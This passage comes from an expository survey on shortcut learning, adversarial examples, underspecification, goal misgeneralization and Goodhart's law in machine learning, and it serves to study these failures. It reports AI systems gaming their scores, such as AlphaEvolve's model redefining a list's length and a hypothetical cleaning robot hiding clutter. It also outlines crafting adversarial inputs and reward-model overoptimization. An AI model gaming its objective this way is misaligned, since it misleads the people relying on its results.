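Testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see. It might then do well at every hospital but still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

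### The photographer's tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut by examining which pixels a classifier used. Their method works backward from the classifier's output score, dividing it among the pixels by how much each contributed. This produces a heatmap of the image.

One study compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos covering 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet. The other was an older method, not a neural network, that summarized small patterns in several regions of the picture and drew a linear boundary between the classes. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older method.

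The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one such photo, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the network's answer did not change. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labeled the picture a horse.

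Clever Hans was a horse, famous around 1900, that seemed able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he relied on subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), nobody noticed the tags in the photo collection for many years, not even the organizers of the competition that used it. The organizers had gathered the photos automatically from Flickr.

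Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only the older classifier used the tag. It had separate features for different regions of the picture, which made a mark in one corner easy to use. The network had already learned from ImageNet's larger and more varied collection, which included zebras and sorrel (reddish-brown) horses. But the network used plain blue strips along the borders of photos as evidence of an airplane. The researchers had made photos square by repeating the edge pixels, which usually produced these strips on airplane photos. They missed the problem when they looked at heatmaps by hand and found it only after software grouped similar heatmaps together.

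### The tank story

The best-known story about a shortcut is probably untrue. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. The network classifies 100 held-out photos perfectly but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The original tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

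*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, found no original source. The versions differ on nearly everything, including the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or film development. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman traces the story to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". In a book also published in 1992, Hubert Dreyfus told it in nearly the same words but did not call it a legend.

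At least part of the story is based on a real project. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither his recollections nor the 1964 paper mentions a failure like the one in the story. A related report from 1962 describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, the clue the network supposedly used.

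The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described a possible origin of the story in a 2013 email. He recalled attending a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier and suggesting from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. The essay concludes that people probably came to repeat his suggestion as fact. This can't be proved because the Army's reports were classified, but there is no direct evidence that the failure happened.

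In another popular example, a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. This example is misleading because the researchers deliberately trained the classifier badly to see whether people would notice.

The essay also argues that the tank story exaggerates how much damage shortcuts usually do. It cites a 2011 study in which a car classifier's score fell from 57% on the collection it was trained on to 36% on a different one, a large drop but still above chance. The pneumonia network also got worse in Indiana without becoming useless.

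### Adversarial examples

Some of the cues that networks use are invisible to people, unlike a hospital's token or a photographer's tag. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. To find one, an attacker can use gradient descent on the pixels instead of the weights, moving the picture step by step toward the wrong class while keeping the total change within a small limit.

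Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such examples come from real patterns in the data that people don't use, whereas many researchers had regarded them as malfunctions. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. If a feature's average is 0.3 and an attacker can lower y × f(x) by 0.5 on every image, the average falls to −0.2, so the feature is useful on ordinary images but misleading on altered ones. The usual loss rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

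To test this, the researchers altered each training picture in CIFAR-10 until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it as that class. In one version, all pictures from the same class got the same wrong label, so every picture of a dog might still look like a dog to a person but be labeled "frog". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

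The new network was right 43.7% of the time, where guessing gives 10%. If it had learned only from what people see, it would have called ordinary dogs frogs and been wrong nearly every time. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that are also present in ordinary frogs.

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment. They used a network trained to resist attacks to build a set of pictures that kept mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data and not only from the training method.

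Other researchers raised several objections:

- Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made changes that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. They fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard method. A network trained on these pictures and their wrong labels got only 2.5% of ordinary pictures right, so the changes contained no useful features.
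- Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, examined the version with random wrong labels. He found that faint robust features, which had leaked into the altered pictures, could account for an accuracy of at least 23.5% out of 88%.
- Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn the original task from a completely mislabeled training set even when nobody has altered the pictures. He considers the experiment a special case of learning from another model's errors.

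Goh's objection has less force against the version with fixed wrong labels, because the visible features of each picture in that version consistently point to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result but replied that they had only claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, so fixing malfunctions would not remove the problem. That weaker claim has held up better than the title of their paper. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of a particular network.

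It is also unclear how strange the useful but fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are closely tied to meaningful patterns, while others are artifacts of the dataset.

A newer explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping features. With two units, for example, three features can point in directions 120 degrees apart, but activating one with strength 1 lowers the reading of each of the other two by 0.5. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that attacks activate many of these interfering features at once. Interference was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones.

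The two explanations may be compatible. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on adversarial examples makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In artificial data where the researchers chose which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Even so, the paper calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question.

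### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which include cows on beaches and horses without copyright tags, has fixed some of these problems, but not all. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with captions. When OpenAI researchers attached a handwritten note with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Written words in a picture often predict its caption, much as the copyright tag predicted horses.

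Backgrounds still affect recognition. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) reports that CLIP models recognized polar bears much more reliably on snow than on grass. The researchers chose backgrounds because they caused trouble for one such model, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

Models that combine vision and language can also take a shortcut by relying on what they already know about an object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. The models averaged about 17% accuracy. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings had prompted the familiar answer. The models date from early 2025, and later ones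 may do better.

### Answering without the image

In the extreme case, a system answers questions about a picture without using the picture. Early collections of image questions made this possible. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. The people who wrote these questions had usually asked about things they could see in the picture. The researchers reduced the problem by pairing each question with two similar pictures that had different answers.

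The same problem appeared in larger models. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini Pro answered 42.9% of the questions in MMMU without seeing the pictures that go with them. MMMU is a set of college-level problems, most with four answer options. According to the researchers, some questions need only general knowledge, and others may have been in the training data. Models scored 17 to 27 percentage points lower on MMMU-Pro, a stricter version that leaves out questions text-only models could answer and offers more options.

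A model that hasn't trained on a benchmark can miss patterns in its questions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues therefore trained a language model on the text of most of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, without showing it any pictures. If the model does well, the wording gives away answers. They found such patterns even in benchmarks meant specifically to measure vision.

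Medical benchmarks have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with no access to the images ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays. Leading commercial models also described images that nobody had given them, and sometimes reported signs of disease. They scored noticeably lower when the researchers told them there was no image and asked them to guess.

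## What happens to goals the test leaves out

No fitness test lists everything its designers want. Under the weak form of the claim that these systems depend on their fitness tests, the search sacrifices an omitted goal whenever doing so raises the score. If the goal doesn't affect the score, chance and inductive bias determine whether the system meets it. A separate problem occurs when the test rewards the right goal, but the system learns a different one that would earn the same reward throughout training. The two problems are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

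### Goals that compete with the score

Christian Gagné and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system of lenses. According to Lehman and colleagues, the design did twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably the best possible. It also met the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. The specifications allowed this, although a designer would take for granted that a lens has to be small enough to make.

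A similar omission led an algorithm used by William Punch's team to place all its carbon atoms at one point. The physicists working with the team wanted a new low-energy structure resembling a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. They asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked in return why the physics model had allowed it. The energy model supplied the score, so the search would keep atoms apart only if the model penalized putting them together.

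Lehman and colleagues give a third example, in which Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Evolution produced layouts that scored very high on the fitness test, a standard criterion from geology, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept them. Lehman and colleagues conclude that experts often don't think to exclude solutions they find ridiculous. It is less clear here that realism conflicted with a high score. Many more unnatural layouts than natural ones may fit the echoes.

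When an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

Russell says that variables left out of the objective are often, but not always, set to extreme values. The color of a lens housing has no effect on the image, so a search for a better image does not push the color to an extreme. A variable moves to an extreme when something connects it to the score, such as a shared budget of space, money or time.

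### When an omission must be costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which any omission eventually does harm. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources prevent all of them from rising indefinitely. A machine's score depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The machine pushes this score as high as it will go.

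Their first theorem is that every attribute the score leaves out ends at its minimum if this process settles down. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the score. The machine could use those resources to raise an attribute that does count. That would raise the score, so the process could not have settled at its highest point.

A small example shows how quickly the damage can grow. Let the person's utility be

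U = ln x + ln y + ln z, with x + y + z = 30.

The best division is 10 of each, where U is 6.91. Now suppose that the score is only ln x + ln y.

| z | x and y | Score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 each | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 12.5 each | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 14.5 each | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 0.1 | 14.95 each | 5.41 | 3.11 |
| 0.01 | 14.995 each | 5.42 | 0.81 |

Between the last two rows, the score rises by only 0.006 while U falls by 2.3. As z approaches zero, U falls without limit, although the score can never exceed 5.42. A search that started from x = y = 5 and z = 20 would have looked successful at first, because U would have risen from 6.21 to 6.91 before falling.

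The second theorem concerns when optimizing the score will eventually take utility below any given level, however low, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a *compact* set, which here means that they do not stretch off to infinity. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.

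Diminishing returns are the typical reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, the sensitivity of x is 1/x, so another unit adds about 0.1 to U when x is 10 and about 0.05 when x is 20. The second theorem applies if every sensitivity falls toward zero as its attribute grows, given some further conditions on how utility and resource use add up across attributes.

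Real cases can break these assumptions, since the attribute the score leaves out may not be able to fall far. If something outside the score kept z at 8 or more, U would end at 6.88, which is hardly a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration is a recommendation system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the score counted, optimization eventually reduced utility. But if no attribute can go below zero, this loss has a limit. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20, while a search that maximizes the sum of two attributes ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

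The theorems also require a score that always rises with the quantities it measures. A test that stopped rewarding x and y at 12 each would not favor lowering z once both reached that level, but it would not protect z either, because z could be anywhere from 0 to 6 without affecting the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze two remedies. The first is to make the machine keep every attribute the score omits at its starting value, so that raising a suitably chosen score also raises utility. They acknowledge that this is hard when the list of attributes is long and unknown. The second is to let the person change the score along the way. Starting from x = y = 5 and z = 20, the person would include x and y in the score, because another unit of either adds about 0.2 to U, while another unit of z adds 0.05. When all three reach 10, another unit of any of them adds the same amount to U, so the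 process should stop there.

This second method requires that the machine not waste resources and that it change the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the machine can destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in score, the only sure way to prevent a loss is to switch it off immediately.

### Behavior that costs nothing

A score often leaves a choice open because several solutions do equally well. *Underspecification* is the case where many solutions pass a test equally well and behave differently outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, introduce it with a simple model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible,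 infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

per day, so early data reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two versions fit the early case counts equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the search began.

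They then looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. The copies of each network did almost equally well on ordinary ImageNet photos. The researchers then gave them *stress tests*, which check behavior that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some used distorted versions of the ImageNet photos, and one used ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

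The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos was little or no guide to its accuracy on distorted ones. The copies also made different mistakes. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photos and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

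Chance, however, explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated photos. Average accuracy fell by 56 percentage points, and most of that drop was common to all the copies. If their scores followed a bell curve, the best of the 50 would have been right only about 25% of the time, so training many copies and keeping the best one would not have produced a classifier that could handle pixelated photos. But changing the seed explores only a few of the solutions that pass the test, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative.

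The variation can also matter socially. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from Google, five times from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether the models rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to one about a man or one about a woman, and compared these associations with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more than others. Someone choosing a model by its standard test score would not have seen this difference.

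In one medical example, ten networks that detect eye disease in diabetic patients differed only in the random starting values used for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave almost the same confidence scores on images from the four familiar camera types but markedly different scores on images from the fifth.

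D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, in which different solutions score equally well, from cases in which the wrong solution scores higher. In the example with cows and camels, training would lead every copy of a network to rely on the background. With underspecification, copies can differ, and one may happen to behave as intended. Thompson's circuit is a similar case, since its score did not depend on how it would behave at 43°C.

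The distinction affects whether adding a missing goal to the test lowers the original score. In the example with x, y and z, restoring z always reduces x or y. But if several solutions score equally well and one of them also has the desired behavior, adding that behavior to the test needn't lower the original score. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that this is often possible, though someone has to think of the behavior first.

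### A goal that matched only during training

In the video game CoinRun, a player runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The network learned to reach the coin reliably, even in levels it had never seen.

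The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that a system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one intended. An agent that had only lost its skill would instead walk into an enemy or get stuck.

Sims's falling towers earned high scores, but the CoinRun network earned a low score on the new levels because it missed the coin, so the score was not at fault in the same way. During training, though, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward could not favor either. Langosco and colleagues describe this as a form of underspecification. The choice depended little on the random seed, unlike the image classifiers' behavior on pixelated photos. The network learned to go right in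 repeated training runs, which points to an inductive bias toward the simpler rule.

They found the same problem in other games:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether color or shape mattered.
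- An agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

The last example shows how a means can turn into a goal. While keys were scarce, collecting every key was a good way to open as many chests as possible. Keys also gave the agent a target more often than chests did, which may have made key collecting easier to learn.

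It can be hard to say what goal a network has learned. The CoinRun agent had an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor took the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

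Langosco and colleagues also tried to define what it means to pursue a goal. They count an agent as goal-directed if its path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed set of responses that serve no goal. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and then got lost. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent pursued a goal is an interpretation of its behavior.

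### How later work changed the picture

An agent that hasn't learned to seek the coin can still get it by accident, because the coin is often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, while an agent that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without this comparison, a 59% success rate could look like partial understanding of the goal.

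A little variety in training can make a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere, so the training levels didn't have to include every possible position. In the maze, the mouse improved as Langosco and colleagues enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

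The *CoinRun* paper describes another approach, in which the agent keeps learning in the altered levels without reward. The paper reports that this agent learned the correct goal. The method needs experience of the new setting, so it helps only after the difference between the two goals has appeared.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents to minimize their largest *regret* in any level instead of maximizing their average reward. Regret is the difference between the most reward an agent could have got in a level and the reward it got. Suppose a coin worth 10 points is at the right-hand end in 99% of levels, and an agent always runs right and misses every coin placed elsewhere. Its average reward is 9.9, so training for a high average can stop there, with only 0.1 points left to gain. But its regret in the worst level is the full 10 points, so training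 that minimizes the largest regret would not stop at this agent.

The paper proves more generally that goal misgeneralization can occur when training gets close to the highest average reward, but not when it gets close to the smallest worst-case regret. In experiments with simple simulated grids, existing methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied levels, but they did not always find the policy that the theory requires. The method also needs levels in which the two goals conflict. If the designers' program can only generate levels with the coin at the right-hand end, running right has no regret.

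### Whether pretraining supplies the missing goals

The CoinRun agent learned only from the game, which gave it no evidence that people cared about coins. A large language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of which expresses or assumes what people want, so it might fill in goals that a request or a fitness test leaves out.

Some results from earlier sections support this idea. Prophet, the program repair system that learned from past human patches, often chose the correct patch from many that passed the same tests. The image classifier BiT, trained on 300 million extra images, did much better than ResNet-50 on pixelated photos. BiT was also a larger network, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the extra images.

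In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested more directly whether current models meet unstated requirements. They gave 16 models 205 tasks in simulated settings. The requests looked simple, but a correct solution also had to, for example, protect someone's privacy, meet an accessibility need or avoid a catastrophic mistake. The models could discover these requirements by exploring their surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the tasks.

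This result supports both sides. The best model met unstated requirements in almost half of the tasks, which suggests it had learned something from its training about what people usually want. But it failed the rest, and no other model did better. The researchers designed the tasks to hide their difficulty, so the failure rate for everyday requests may be much lower. A model may fail because it doesn't know that a requirement matters, or because it knows but never looks for the information that would show the requirement applies. Language models simulated the settings, which could have introduced errors. Models released since early 2026 may do better.

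Dharna and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude from their case studies that models trained on internet-scale data have not solved the problem of incomplete objectives and can "supercharge" it. Their evidence is anecdotal. They also give a hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. A language model could easily explain why the owner would object, but hiding things would still score well if training rewarded only the absence of visible clutter.

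A similar problem arose in practice with AlphaEvolve, when its language model redefined the length of a list to raise its score. The model's training had certainly included many correct uses of "length", but that did not keep the false solution out of the search.

Pretraining changes a system's starting point and inductive bias, but further training still optimizes the score. Pretraining should help most when several solutions score equally well, because the model may then settle on the one people would want. It should help less when an unstated goal conflicts with the score, because training will then move the model away from even a well-chosen starting point. Lambert describes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which can slow or limit this drift. The penalty is a rough version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy, since it discourages change in general, including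 useful change, without anyone having to list what should stay the same.

We can't tell from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's pass rate which of these two situations holds. A more direct experiment would take two copies of one pretrained model and train each on a different score, with both scores leaving out the same goal. Meeting the goal would lower the reward under only one of the scores. If pretraining supplies goals but doesn't protect them, the copy trained on that score should stop meeting the goal much sooner than the other copy.

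## Why stronger optimization widens the gap between score and goal

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources, a search can first raise utility and then destroy it while its score keeps rising. Their score omits something people value, but a complete score that is inaccurate can also mislead more as a search continues. Both are examples of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

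Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- *Regressional*: the score contains noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors.
- *Extremal*: the search reaches unusual candidates, for which the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching more.
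- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the measure for their own ends, as when villagers supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so they can arise even when a program does nothing but keep the best of a batch.

### Noise alone

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The value and error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the score is s, the expected true value is s/2. Because the value and error have the same distribution, they contribute equally to the score on average, so each has an expected size of half of s.

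The score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal numbers averages 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. The winner's value averages half of that, 1.09.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's value with an error-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
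| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The value keeps rising, but the amount by which the score exceeds it also grows, from 1.09 to 2.72. The gap widens, even though the test is no less accurate, because a larger batch contains more extreme errors for the selection to pick out.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for the expected value when the value and the error have unequal variances. With means of zero, it is the score times Var(value)/(Var(value) + Var(error)). If the error has four times the variance of the value, the expected value is only a fifth of the score.

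*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this may be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Here the correction is to halve every score, which makes the forecasts accurate on average but doesn't change which candidate ranks first.

### When value stops rising or falls

More selection always helps on average in this example, so an assumption has to fail before value can fall.

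The error may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as the minimum score rises, the average value of the candidates that reach it can fall back to the average for all candidates. This happens when errors are independent of value and have a sufficiently heavy tail, while value has a much lighter one.

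The table shows this for a value drawn from a standard normal distribution. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Minimum score | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

A score of 30 requires either a value that practically never occurs or a very large error, and the error is far more likely. The value falls because the error's distribution has a heavier tail than the value's. The heavy-tailed error also has a larger standard deviation, 1.7 instead of 1, but that doesn't explain the fall, since a normal error with the same standard deviation would give about 7.5 in the last row. If value and error had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the symmetry argument would still give s/2.

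El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines how optimization affects the goal. They call the law weak when further optimization doesn't help the goal and strong when it harms it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a version that doesn't assume independent errors.

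Heavy tails also undermine the penalty that Lambert describes for keeping a language model close to its original. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*. For each possible reply, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. Suppose the original model's rewards follow the heavy-tailed distribution above. If training gave replies with rewards over 1,000 a combined probability of 0.001, the average reward would rise by about 1.5 at a divergence of only 0.013. Giving replies with rewards over a million a combined probability of one in a million would raise it just as much, at a divergence of 0.00003. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would need a divergence of at least 1.1. A heavy-tailed error can therefore give a model an enormous reward while it stays close to the original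 and becomes no more useful. Kwa and colleagues proved that such models exist, but did not prove that training would find them.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts and searching for texts with unusually high rewards. The results mostly pointed to light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They could not search every possible text, so they could not rule out rare texts with extreme rewards. Finding light-tailed rewards also suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

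Value can stop rising even when errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on the candidate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, value is standard normal. Candidates with values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. The test is unbiased, since the errors average zero at every level of value, but nearly all high scores go to mediocre candidates. Those that score at least 1 have an average value of 0.74, and those that score at least 3 have an average of only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 as the minimum score rises. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because candidates with values near 1 need a slightly smaller error to score high. Either way, the average can't grow without limit, as it would if the light-tailed errors were independent of value.

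### Overoptimizing a reward model

To measure this effect in language models, researchers need to know the true value of each reply. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the *gold* model and defined its scores as the true values. They used it to label the better reply in each pair, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

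They used two methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. The gold reward at first rose and then fell, and these formulas fitted it well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. The constants α and β differ between the methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

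For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root, so choosing from 1,000 replies gives d = 2.4. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or about 150 replies. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

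Larger proxies withstood more optimization. With the same data and language model, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

Several other results bear on how to avoid the decline:

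- More comparisons helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. It did not overoptimize more, and the two peaked at almost the same divergence.
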